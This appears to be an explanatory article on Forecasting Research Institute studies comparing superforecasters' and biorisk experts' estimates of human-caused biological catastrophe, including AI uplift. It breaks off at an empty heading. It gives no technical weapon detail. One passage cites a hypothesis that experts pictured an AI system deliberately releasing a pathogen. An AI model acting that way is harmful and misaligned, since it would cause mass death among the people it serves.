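# Superforecasters and domain experts on catastrophic biological risk from AI

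## The question and the two kinds of forecaster

A human-caused biological catastrophe is an outbreak that people start, by accident or on purpose, and that kills on a very large scale. There are too few past cases to calculate the probability of one, so researchers ask people for their judgment. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that studies methods of forecasting, has asked both superforecasters, who qualify through a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and domain experts, who qualify through knowledge of biology, biosecurity (the protection of people against dangerous biological agents) or a related field. In 2025 FRI also asked both groups how much artificial intelligence would raise the risk.

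Superforecasters and domain experts can give very different answers. In a 2022 tournament, FRI asked how likely genetically engineered pathogens were to cause human extinction by 2100. The median biorisk expert answered 1% and the median superforecaster 0.01%, as Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post she wrote with FRI. The two groups were much closer on less extreme outcomes, so the size of their disagreement depends a good deal on the exact question.

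### Who superforecasters are

The name "superforecaster" goes back to a set of contests funded by the US intelligence agencies. Their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers, collected their probabilities for world events and sent daily forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against the outcomes. Participants answered about 100 questions a year, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. The Good Judgment Project, a team based largely at the University of Pennsylvania, won by a wide margin.

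*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) described how the project found its best forecasters. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a forecaster gave each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. After the first year, the project put the five best performers from each of its twelve experimental conditions, 60 people and roughly the top 2%, into five teams of twelve.

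If the superforecasters had merely been lucky in the first year, their scores should have moved back toward the average in the second, but they did not. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, they averaged 0.25 (lower is better) on forecasts made in the first week, while the other groups averaged 0.38 to 0.46. On forecasts made in the last week, they averaged 0.07 and the other groups 0.16 to 0.26. Some of that lead probably came from teamwork rather than selection, because the superforecasters worked in teams of equally able people and ordinary participants did not.

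Most of the questions concerned politics, and they resolved soon. A typical one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Over four years the project gathered forecasts on more than 500 events. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) wrote that these ranged from changes of leadership and international negotiations to economic shifts and pandemics. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. The period from 2022 to 2100 is about 280 times as long as that average. It is unsettled whether skill at forecasting events months ahead carries over to rare events decades ahead. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledged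 limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with unprecedented events.

The label now applies to more people than the original 60. FRI's 89 superforecasters in 2022 had either received the title in a 2015 study of the project or finished near the top of later short-run tournaments held by its spinoff company, Good Judgment Inc. Knowledge of biology played no part in their selection.

### What each group knows that the other does not

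FRI credited both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future" in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, its summary of the tournament. The expert's claim rests on understanding how things work. A virologist can judge whether most people who attempt a task fail at it even though it looks simple in a textbook, or whether a new technique removes a difficulty that earlier attackers faced. A generalist has to take such judgments from others, and may not know which specialist to believe. Experts also supply explanations, which decision-makers often need more than a percentage because they have to know what drives a risk to reduce it.

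Superforecasters have scored track records. Anyone can check whether the events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, a property called calibration. Few experts have such a record, and their standing rests on publications and positions instead. This can make it hard for policymakers to choose among experts, as Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, argued in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Even if the best expert in a field beats the average forecaster, a policymaker may be unable to tell which expert is best, and then has to choose between a proven forecaster and an ordinary expert. They added that professional obligations can keep experts from giving their true opinion, and that outsiders face less of this pressure.

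The best amateur forecasters are often said to beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. Leech and Yagudin traced this claim to an unpublished study that combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than it used for the analysts'. In a like-for-like comparison, the lead fell to 10% and was not statistically significant. The study also had no pool made up only of superforecasters, as a representative of Good Judgment confirmed after Arb published *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). That review found surprisingly few studies comparing top forecasters with domain experts.

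The forecasting company Hypermind tracked how well people forecast the answers to 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. These experts had chosen to take part in forecasting, so other experts might do worse. Still, a lead of a few percent on short-run questions is weak evidence for preferring one side's estimate for 2100 when the two sides differ a hundredfold.

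### The terms

The *median forecast* is the middle answer when a group's answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If five people say 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the median is 1%, while the mean is above 5% because of the one high answer. Extreme answers therefore have little effect on the median, but it doesn't show how much people disagree, and in a small group it can depend on one person's answer. The expert median of 1% for extinction comes from a closing survey that only seven biorisk experts completed, so it is the fourth of seven ranked answers.

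A *base rate* is how often something has happened in the past, per year or per person, used as a starting estimate. For example, the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States between 1970 and 2007 was 1 in 3.5 million. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate the rate, which here covers one country over 38 years. Starting the count in 2002 would give a far lower rate, and the calculation can't show which span is right. The Good Judgment Project taught many of its participants to start from reference classes and avoid neglecting base rates, in a course that took about 45 minutes and measurably improved their scores. When an event has never occurred, this method has less data to draw on. Forecasters then have to reason from whatever relevant evidence exists, or choose a wider class of events that did occur and argue about how similar they are.

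AI became part of the question because of the concern that language models, the systems behind chatbots, could give many more people skills that few now have. The same person seldom has both advanced training in biology and the desire to commit mass murder. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

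*Uplift* is the increase in a person's success at a task from having an AI system in addition to other tools. If 20 of 100 novices completed a laboratory exercise with an internet search and 30 of 100 did so with a language model as well, the uplift would be ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Uplift at one task does not necessarily increase the risk of an attack, because an attack requires many tasks and someone who wants to carry it out.

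A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that something else has happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert in 2025 put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% assuming AI had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The second number doesn't measure how likely AI is to match the virologists. It may also include more than the effect of that one ability, because a forecaster told to imagine AI that strong may also imagine other powerful tools arriving with it and raise the estimate to account for them.

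### Why two figures often cannot be compared

Reports on biological risk tend to quote percentages side by side, even though the events being forecast differ in how many people die, over what period, and from what cause. FRI's own questions differ in these ways too.

| Outcome | Period | Cause | Asked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 deaths | By 2050 | Biological weapons; states and other actors counted separately | 2022 tournament |
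| More than 1,000 deaths | By 2050 | Escape from a laboratory | 2022 tournament |
| More than 100,000 deaths | By 2050 | Biological weapons; states and other actors counted separately | 2022 tournament |
| More than 100,000 deaths | The single year 2028 | Any human cause, accident or attack | 2025 survey |
| More than 1% of humanity dead within five years | By 2100 | Engineered and non-engineered pathogens, asked separately | 2022 tournament |
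| At least 10% of humanity dead within five years ("catastrophe") | By 2100 | The same | 2022 tournament |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive ("extinction") | By 2100 | The same | 2022 tournament |

These thresholds are far apart. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, some 800 times the 100,000 deaths in the 2025 question, so an event that meets the lower threshold may still fall far short of the higher one.

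The two sets of questions also classify causes differently, so the answers to one cannot simply be substituted for the answers to the other. The questions on 1%, 10% and extinction divide pathogens by whether someone has engineered them, while the questions on weapons and laboratory escapes divide events by how they began. Under the first set, an engineered pathogen that escaped by accident counts as engineered, and an attack with an unmodified natural pathogen counts as non-engineered, along with ordinary epidemics.

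For laboratory escapes and weapons, FRI asked for an expected number of events rather than a probability, partly because the origin of an outbreak may stay in doubt. If a panel of experts later gives a 30% chance that a deadly outbreak began in a laboratory, that outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event.

Williams compared the tournament's results with several estimates from elsewhere, which add further definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord's 3.3% is for "existential catastrophe" by 2120, which includes a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects that leaves survivors. A 2008 figure of 2.05% from Sandberg and Bostrom is for extinction by 2100. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave 0.17% in 2021 for a fall in population of more than 95% by 2100. Extinction would itself be a fall of more than 95%, so anyone who gives extinction a 2% chance must give such a fall at least 2%. Differing definitions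 therefore cannot explain why the Metaculus figure is lower than the one from Sandberg and Bostrom, and the two groups must have disagreed about the risk.

The form of the question can also affect the estimate. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He also noted that there is very little research on forecasting tiny probabilities.

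### From a yearly risk to a risk by 2100

Differences of period are the easiest to repair, given an assumption. Suppose an event has a 0.3% chance of happening in any one year, and that this chance stays the same from 2022 to 2100, which is 78 years. The chance of getting through one year without it is 99.7%, or 0.997. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.997 multiplied by itself 78 times, about 0.79. That leaves roughly a 21% chance of at least one event. In general, for a yearly probability p and a number of years n:

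chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Multiplying 0.3% by 78 instead gives 23.4%, or 0.234, which is the expected number of events. A future with two events counts double in this figure. The expected number is close to the probability of at least one event when the risk is small, but the gap widens as the risk grows. At 1.5% a year, the expected number over the same 78 years is 1.17, while the chance of at least one event is 69%.

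Teams in the 2022 tournament used annual base rates to estimate the chance, by 2100, of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The rates they mentioned ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%, depending on which centuries and epidemics they included, and were most often between 0.3% and 0.35%. Those last two rates compound to 21% and 24% by 2100, in line with the 20–24% that several teams wrote down. The 0.3% rate happens to equal the experts' baseline in the 2025 survey, but that baseline is for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while the tournament rate is for historical epidemics that would kill 80 million people at today's population.

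Applying the formula in reverse converts the experts' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 into about 0.013% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.01% into about 0.00013% a year. Both conversions assume the risk is spread evenly over the century. A forecaster who expects dangerous skills to become common, or defences to improve, would spread it unevenly, and readers can't tell from the cumulative figure alone which decades that forecaster considers most dangerous.

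## The 2022 tournament and its forecasts of biological risk

Both extinction figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. An ordinary forecasting tournament suits this subject badly because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 within a useful time. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, named this slow feedback as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of finding near-term events that reliably stand in for distant ones. The 2022 tournament therefore rewarded participants for more than accuracy and brought superforecasters and experts together to argue.

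### Participants, stages and prizes

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from several fields. FRI classified 14 of the experts as biorisk experts. According to Williams, these 14 included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors, a professor and two people in advisory posts, with some holding more than one role. Six worked on health security, while only four gave computational biology, synthetic biology or bioengineering as their field. The biorisk experts therefore had quite different knowledge, and many were early in their careers.

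*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then placed superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, where they could discuss and revise their forecasts. Next, FRI merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, the merged groups saw other groups' forecasts and arguments, and everyone could revise once more. Each team also wrote a shared page with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the points its members still disputed.

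FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030. For some questions, it also asked participants to predict their peers' answers and rewarded those who came closest. Participants could earn money for their explanations too. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the recruitment notice, said participants would write explanations meant to change other people's minds in the right direction.

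The tournament had 59 questions, many with several dates. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives a total of 172, apparently because it counts each date separately. Fourteen of the 59 questions concerned biology, and FRI required forecasts on three of those and left the other eleven optional. According to Clancy, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. One recalled in a comment under FRI's announcement that a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes.

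### The questions without a debate

FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in two surveys, one before the tournament and one after it, and requested numbers without reasons. It feared that if participants debated how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity and wrote down their reasoning, they would produce information that could help someone cause harm. All 89 superforecasters and all 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed the second. FRI's published medians come from the second survey.

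As a result, the extinction forecasts are the most widely quoted figures and the hardest to examine. Participants debated for months whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, and their team pages record the arguments, but there is no such record for extinction. Nobody had to defend the 1% or 0.01% estimate against the other side, and readers can't find out whether the seven experts had the same kind of event in mind.

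### The medians

The table below gives the median answers, and its last column shows the expert figure divided by the superforecaster figure. As before, "catastrophe" means at least 10% of humanity dead, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people left. Most of the figures come from Williams. The 2030 and 2050 figures for deaths above 1% of humanity come from Clancy, who took them from the tournament's full report.

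| Outcome | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closing survey, by 2100** | | | |
| Extinction, engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Extinction, natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe, natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| **Main tournament, more than 1% of humanity killed** | | | |
| Engineered pathogen, by 2030 | 1.22% | 0.25% | 4.9 |
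| Engineered pathogen, by 2050 | 8% | 1.5% | 5.3 |
| Engineered pathogen, by 2100 | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen, by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Natural pathogen, by 2050 | 5% | 1.69% | 3.0 |
| Natural pathogen, by 2100 | 8.14% | 3.6% | 2.2 |
| **Main tournament, expected number of events by 2050** | | | |
| Laboratory escape, more than 1,000 deaths | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Attack by a non-state actor, more than 1,000 deaths | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
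| Attack by a state, more than 1,000 deaths | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attack by a non-state actor, more than 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Attack by a state, more than 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

"Natural" is shorthand for "not genetically engineered".

The experts' figure was 100 times the superforecasters' on only one question. On the other questions where the experts gave the higher figure, it was between 1.4 and 5.6 times as high. The superforecasters gave the higher figure on four questions. Two of those differences are small enough to ignore (0.85% versus 1%, and 0.5 versus 0.68 of an event), but the two on large attacks are harder to dismiss.

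Superforecasters also do not seem to have simply projected past rates into the future. Their median forecast for natural pathogens was 3.6%, about a sixth of the 20–24% that several teams derived from historical epidemics. The experts' median was 8.14%, a little over a third of the historical figure.

Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, converted the cumulative forecasts into yearly ones to see when each group expected the danger to come. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the superforecasters' medians imply a nearly level risk of 0.04% a year until 2030, 0.06% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% for the rest of the century. The experts' medians imply a higher risk before 2050, at 0.18% a year until 2030 and 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, but the same 0.05% after that. Clancy considered the changes over time weak evidence because most were much smaller than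 the uncertainty in the medians and there were only 14 biorisk experts.

### Where the hundredfold gap arises

Any pathogen that causes extinction must first kill more than 1% of humanity and then more than 10%. Dividing each median by the median for the next lower threshold gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a disaster that passed one threshold was to pass the next.

| Step, for an engineered pathogen by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
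|---|---|---|---|
| It kills more than 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Having killed 1%, it kills at least 10% | 29% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Having killed 10%, it causes extinction | 33% | 1.25% | 27 |

The three ratios multiply to 100. The percentages in the lower two rows were calculated by dividing one median by another, so no forecaster gave them directly. The forecasts for the 1% threshold come from the main tournament, and the rest come from the smaller closing survey. Even so, the pattern is too strong to result from rounding. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities that an engineered pathogen would cause an enormous disaster, but very different probabilities that a disaster that had killed some 800 million people would go on to kill almost everyone else.

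For natural pathogens, the same division gives about a 1.2% chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction in the experts' forecasts, and about 0.2% in the superforecasters'. Both groups thought a catastrophe was more likely to lead to extinction if the pathogen was engineered, the superforecasters by a factor of about seven and the experts by a factor of about 28. A count of past terrorist attacks is some evidence of how often people try to cause mass death, but almost no evidence of whether any community would survive a pandemic that had already killed a tenth of humanity. Differences over terrorism base rates therefore poorly explain the largest part of the gap.

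The extinction figure matters a great deal for decisions based on these forecasts. Clancy compared the health and income benefits of faster scientific progress with the harm from biological disasters that new knowledge might make possible. In his model, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the added yearly risk of death stays below roughly 0.15% and civilisation survives. The tournament's forecasts implied an added risk of 0.002% to 0.04%, so if civilisation survives, the benefits outweigh the harm under either group's forecast, even though he put the experts' figure at 20 times the superforecasters'.

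The result changed once he included extinction, for which he estimated a 140-fold gap between the groups in yearly risk. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that science should not be sped up if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, while the superforecasters' figures imply this only if the future is worth vastly more. The choice between the groups therefore depends on seven experts' answers to a question that nobody debated.

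### The reversal on large attacks

FRI asked how many biological attacks would kill more than 1,000 people by 2050. The experts' median forecasts were two attacks by non-state actors and 1.4 by states, while the superforecasters' were one of each. Both groups expected more attacks in those 28 years than history would suggest. According to Williams, no non-state actor is even suspected of having killed that many people with a biological weapon, and the only state to do so in the 20th century was Japan, which used such weapons in China during the Second World War.

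At 100,000 deaths the order was reversed, and superforecasters expected more attacks than experts did. The median expert expected no attacks by states or non-state actors. The median superforecaster expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by non-state actors, or about 0.19 in total, which allows at most a 19% chance of any such attack.

The experts expected people to believe in 2050 that 10.5 countries had active biological weapons programmes, while the superforecasters expected seven. FRI also asked what share of an expert panel would agree that particular countries had such a programme at some time between 2022 and 2050. For Russia, the median biorisk expert answered 95% and the median superforecaster 80%. For the United States, the answers were 8.5% and 30%. General confidence in the restraint of states therefore doesn't explain the experts' forecast of zero. They evidently thought that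 more governments would have these weapons but that none would kill 100,000 people with them, which is coherent because a state may build a weapon and never use it.

### Whether each group's answers fit together

The experts' forecast of zero attacks killing more than 100,000 people seems odd given their answers about engineered pathogens. An attack that killed 10% of humanity would pass that threshold, so anyone who forecasts zero must expect any engineered catastrophe to have a cause other than an attack.

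The problem remains even though the questions covered different periods. The questions about attacks stopped at 2050, while those about catastrophe and extinction ran to 2100, but the experts placed most of the risk before 2050. When FRI asked about an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2050, the median expert answered 8%, compared with 10.25% for the whole period to 2100. Yet the experts expected no attack that killed even 100,000 people by 2050.

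Accidents could account for the gap, because an engineered pathogen that escaped from a laboratory would count toward the 8% but not as an attack. The experts' median forecast was 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050. If the whole 8% came from these escapes, about one in six of them would have to involve an engineered pathogen that killed more than 80 million people. This is possible, but it is a strong claim about accidents, and few people who cite the experts' figures would recognise it as the experts' view.

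Medians can also be inconsistent when almost no individual's answers are. For the median number of attacks to be zero, more than half of the experts who answered must have written zero. For the median probability to be 8%, at least half must have written 8% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least one must have given both answers, but it could have been only one. Among 14 experts, for example, eight might have expected no large attacks and seven might have given an engineered pandemic a probability of 8% or more, with only one person in both groups. Because most of the biological questions were optional, different experts may have answered each one, and it is possible that nobody gave both answers. In that case, the experts would have disagreed among themselves about as sharply as they did with the superforecasters.

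The answer format may also have played a part. An 8% chance of one attack is an expected number of 0.08 attacks, but someone thinking of the most likely outcome would enter zero. Superforecasters are used to probabilities, so they may have been more willing to enter a small fraction.

The superforecasters' medians are easier to reconcile with one another. They gave a 1.5% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by 2050. Even if all of that risk came from deliberate attacks, only about one in twelve of the attacks they expected to kill more than 100,000 people would have to kill 80 million. If some of the risk came from laboratory escapes, that share would be smaller. The superforecasters' overall estimates therefore do not depend on a route that their other answers rule out, though they could still be wrong.

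Williams offered two explanations for why the experts gave high estimates of overall risk but moderate estimates for particular routes. One or both groups may not have connected their answers to the broad questions with their answers to the narrow ones, or the experts may have had in mind a route that FRI had not asked about, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen. FRI defined a non-state actor as any individual, group or organisation without a direct official tie to a government, and an expert could reasonably have thought that an AI system was none of these. That expert would then count a pandemic caused by an AI system in the forecast for engineered pathogens but not in the number of attacks by non-state actors.

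It is hard to choose between these explanations. The one about AI is right only if at least some of the experts gave substantial weight to an unusual scenario, and the surveys on catastrophe and extinction didn't collect reasons that could confirm this. A failure to connect the answers requires fewer assumptions, because people who answer dozens of questions over several months rarely check each number against the others.

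### How little the groups converged

Between the surveys at the start and end of the tournament, both groups lowered their estimates of extinction risk from natural pathogens by about a factor of ten. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' estimate fell by about as much, while the experts' rose slightly. Estimates of catastrophe risk stayed within the same order of magnitude. Half of the biorisk experts had left by the second survey, but Williams found the same changes among the people who completed both, so the departures were not the cause.

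The gap on extinction from engineered pathogens was therefore nearer to tenfold at the start and grew to a hundredfold. Participants had not debated that question, but the superforecasters had spent months on related ones, including whether AI could kill all but 5,000 people, and may have carried over their conclusions. An estimate that falls tenfold within a few months, without debate on the question itself, is rough, so the superforecasters' 0.01% deserves as much caution as the experts' 1%.

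On the questions that participants did debate, the money and the months of discussion did little to narrow their disagreements. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the tournament's full report, described large disagreement and minimal convergence across its subjects. In a later journal article, Karger and colleagues argued that this would be puzzling if participants had sifted the evidence methodically and updated their beliefs, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they reported that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This evidence concerns AI, and the article's summary contains no equivalent for biology.

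Participants described more ordinary obstacles in their comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One wrote that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details of their forecast. Another had never had a productive argument in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. A third said that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, which left fewer experts to persuade others or be persuaded. Four months of slow written exchange can fail to change minds even when participants are open to argument, so the lack of convergence is only weak evidence that either group was stubborn, and it does not indicate which group was right.

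### AI in the 2022 forecasts

The tournament covered extinction caused by AI as a separate subject. The median AI expert put the probability by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. This gap of 2.6 percentage points is wider than the gap of about one point on engineered pathogens, and FRI named AI as the subject on which the two sides were furthest apart. The ratio, however, was larger for engineered pathogens. The biorisk experts' forecast was a hundred times as high as the superforecasters', while the AI experts' was about eight times as high. The superforecasters considered engineered pathogens a smaller threat of extinction than either AI or nuclear war (0.074%).

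None of the tournament's 14 biological questions asked about AI as a cause. They covered pathogens, attacks, laboratory escapes, weapons programmes, assassinations, declared health emergencies, malaria deaths, vaccines and disease surveillance. Participants could take AI into account, because FRI wanted their overall estimate of what would happen, given the technology and policy they expected. But the medians don't show how much of the risk comes from AI.

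Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, on 30 November. Few participants could have been thinking of a language model that answers a novice's questions about laboratory work, and FRI had not asked how much such a model would matter. The gap between 1% and 0.01% therefore cannot measure how far experts and superforecasters disagree about what AI adds to biological risk.

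## Why the groups differed: written reasons, recruitment and general outlook

The best evidence of how participants reasoned in 2022 comes from the pages on which each team defended its median forecast. Superforecasters and experts worked in the same teams, so the pages mix both groups' arguments, and Williams did not separate them in her summary. She also warned against reading the arguments as a consensus or a complete list, because some forecasters contributed much more than others. The pages therefore show which arguments participants considered, but not which ones persuaded each group.

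### Arguments for low estimates

On most of the questions about biological weapons, no past attack had killed as many people as the question required. Many forecasters expected this to continue because they thought such weapons had little strategic use. They argued that biological weapons can't be aimed reliably, are difficult and expensive to develop, and have no known record of working well. One forecaster could not see why a state would choose them for mass killing when bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons are easier to direct at a target.

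This argument concerns motives and doesn't depend on base rates. It also fits the experts' answers at least as well as the superforecasters'. The experts expected more countries to have weapons programmes, yet their median forecast was that no attack would kill more than 100,000 people.

For natural pathogens, forecasters mostly cited medicine and public health. Antibiotics, vaccines, disease surveillance and better general health make mass death less likely than in earlier centuries, and most forecasters expected technology to provide more ways to fight disease. One team noted that many of the worst past epidemics struck people who had no immunity because the pathogen had never reached them before, as when smallpox came to the Americas. The team argued that an existing human disease is unlikely to do this again now that travel connects most of the world, and that deaths on that scale would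 require a pathogen new to humans. If so, some of the deadliest epidemics on record are poor guides to the next century, regardless of medical progress.

### Arguments for high estimates

Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, so more people and organisations could produce one. Several forecasters thought defending against such a pathogen would be harder than creating it. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it would still be to create one deadly and contagious enough to meet a question's threshold. One team identified a separate disagreement over whether anyone who had such a pathogen would use it successfully. A forecaster could therefore be very optimistic about progress in biotechnology and still give a low probability of catastrophe.

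Some forecasters also responded to the argument about strategic use. They argued that the indiscriminate harm from biological weapons puts off most attackers but could attract a few. A state without nuclear weapons might want a weapon of mass destruction as a deterrent, and a group that wished to kill everyone would not need a weapon it could aim. Technology might also make biological weapons cheaper or easier to direct.

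On natural pathogens, teams noted that climate change and new patterns of land use may cause more diseases to emerge, that travel spreads them faster, and that ageing populations are more vulnerable. Teams cited travel on both sides of the argument. They often listed considerations like these without weighing them against one another, so even a full page of reasons may not explain how a team reached its forecast.

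### What to count as a past case

The sharpest dispute about method was over which events to count in a base rate. Some forecasters wanted to count only confirmed, successful uses of a biological weapon. Others wanted to add attempts and suspected uses, or even cases in which someone might have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Forecasters also disagreed about whether to count only confirmed laboratory escapes or to include suspected escapes and near misses.

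Whether a forecaster counts successful attacks or attempted ones can change the estimate. Suppose ten groups had tried to carry out a large attack over 50 years and all had failed. Counting successes gives a rate of zero. Counting attempts gives 0.2 a year, which the forecaster then multiplies by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance is 2%, the result is 0.004 successful attacks a year, or one every 250 years. The second method also lets the forecaster account for better technology, since a new tool might raise the chance of success from 2% to 4%. However, the forecaster has to estimate that chance without any past successes to draw on.

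When calculating base rates, most forecasters counted only past events that met a question's exact terms, including the number of deaths. This gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons. The exception was the question about attacks by states that kill at least 1,000 people, for which forecasters usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons in China, and sometimes the siege of Caffa in 1346 and the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples in America and Australia.

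The record of very large biological attacks is empty unless it includes one disputed case, the siege of Caffa. Some historians have suggested that the siege brought plague to Europe and so started the Black Death, which killed many millions of people. Williams noted that several sources consider this unlikely.

### Whether base rates explain the gap

A common explanation is that superforecasters gave low figures because they relied on the history of terrorism, while experts looked ahead to what technology would allow. Some evidence supports this. Most forecasters chose a way of counting that usually produced zero, and since superforecasters made up more than half of the participants, many of them probably did so. The Good Judgment Project had also taught many of its forecasters to start from base rates. The experts' median for the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity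 was only 2.6 times the superforecasters', and different choices about what to count could easily produce a difference of that size.

The explanation fits the answers to the questions about attacks much less well. No biological attack is known to have killed 100,000 people, so a forecaster who extended the record would answer zero, as the median expert did. The superforecasters answered above zero, so they must have given some weight to technology, new motives or the possibility that past luck would not last.

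Relying on history would have raised the superforecasters' estimate for natural pathogens, because their estimate was further below the rate of past epidemics than the experts' was.

Nobody wrote down reasons for their extinction forecasts. Attributing the superforecasters' 0.01% to terrorism statistics therefore means inferring their reasoning from other questions, whose write-ups do not separate the two groups. No pathogen has ever caused human extinction, so neither group had a past case to work from, yet their forecasts differed a hundredfold. Base rates may explain part of the modest gap on the 1% threshold, but there is no direct evidence that they explain the gap on extinction.

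### Who the experts were

The groups might also have differed because of how FRI recruited them. It sought experts through advertisements, academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Some experts answered a notice on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement regard existential risk as a priority. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quoted under FRI's announcement. The 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among the 14 biorisk experts could be higher or lower.

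A reader of Williams's post asked where the biorisk experts worked, how senior they were and whether they had already studied global catastrophes, because FRI might have reached people who worried more than the typical expert. The organisers replied that they couldn't give institutions and roles because of confidentiality, but they agreed with his main point. They expected their biorisk experts to be more concerned about catastrophic and existential risks than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference. They added that they didn't know what a representative sample of biorisk experts would look like. They then changed the post to say that the experts were "unlikely" to be representative of the field, instead of that they "may not" be.

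A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested a different selection effect. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for most experts, so the experts who agree to it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that humanity could die out this century. The commenter proposed giving all participants a personality test and recruiting a third group, made up of academics from unrelated fields whose time was equally scarce. If those academics also gave high estimates, subject knowledge would be a less likely explanation for the experts' estimates.

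The results fit poorly with the idea that the biorisk experts were selected for being more alarmed in general. Such experts should have given higher figures throughout, but they expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did, fewer very large attacks, and fewer declared international health emergencies. The results would fit better if the experts were selected for concern about extinction in particular. People who work on existential risk have more reason than most biologists to think about how a disaster might go on to kill the survivors, and the groups disagreed most about this last step. This too is an inference. Only seven experts took the closing survey, so a few recruits from one community could have determined the median.

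Even if selection produced the gap, the experts could still be right. Some people become worried about extinction because their colleagues are, while others take the work because they studied the subject and found the danger serious. But because of how the experts were recruited, the 1% figure can't be described as the view of biologists or biosecurity specialists in general.

### General outlook

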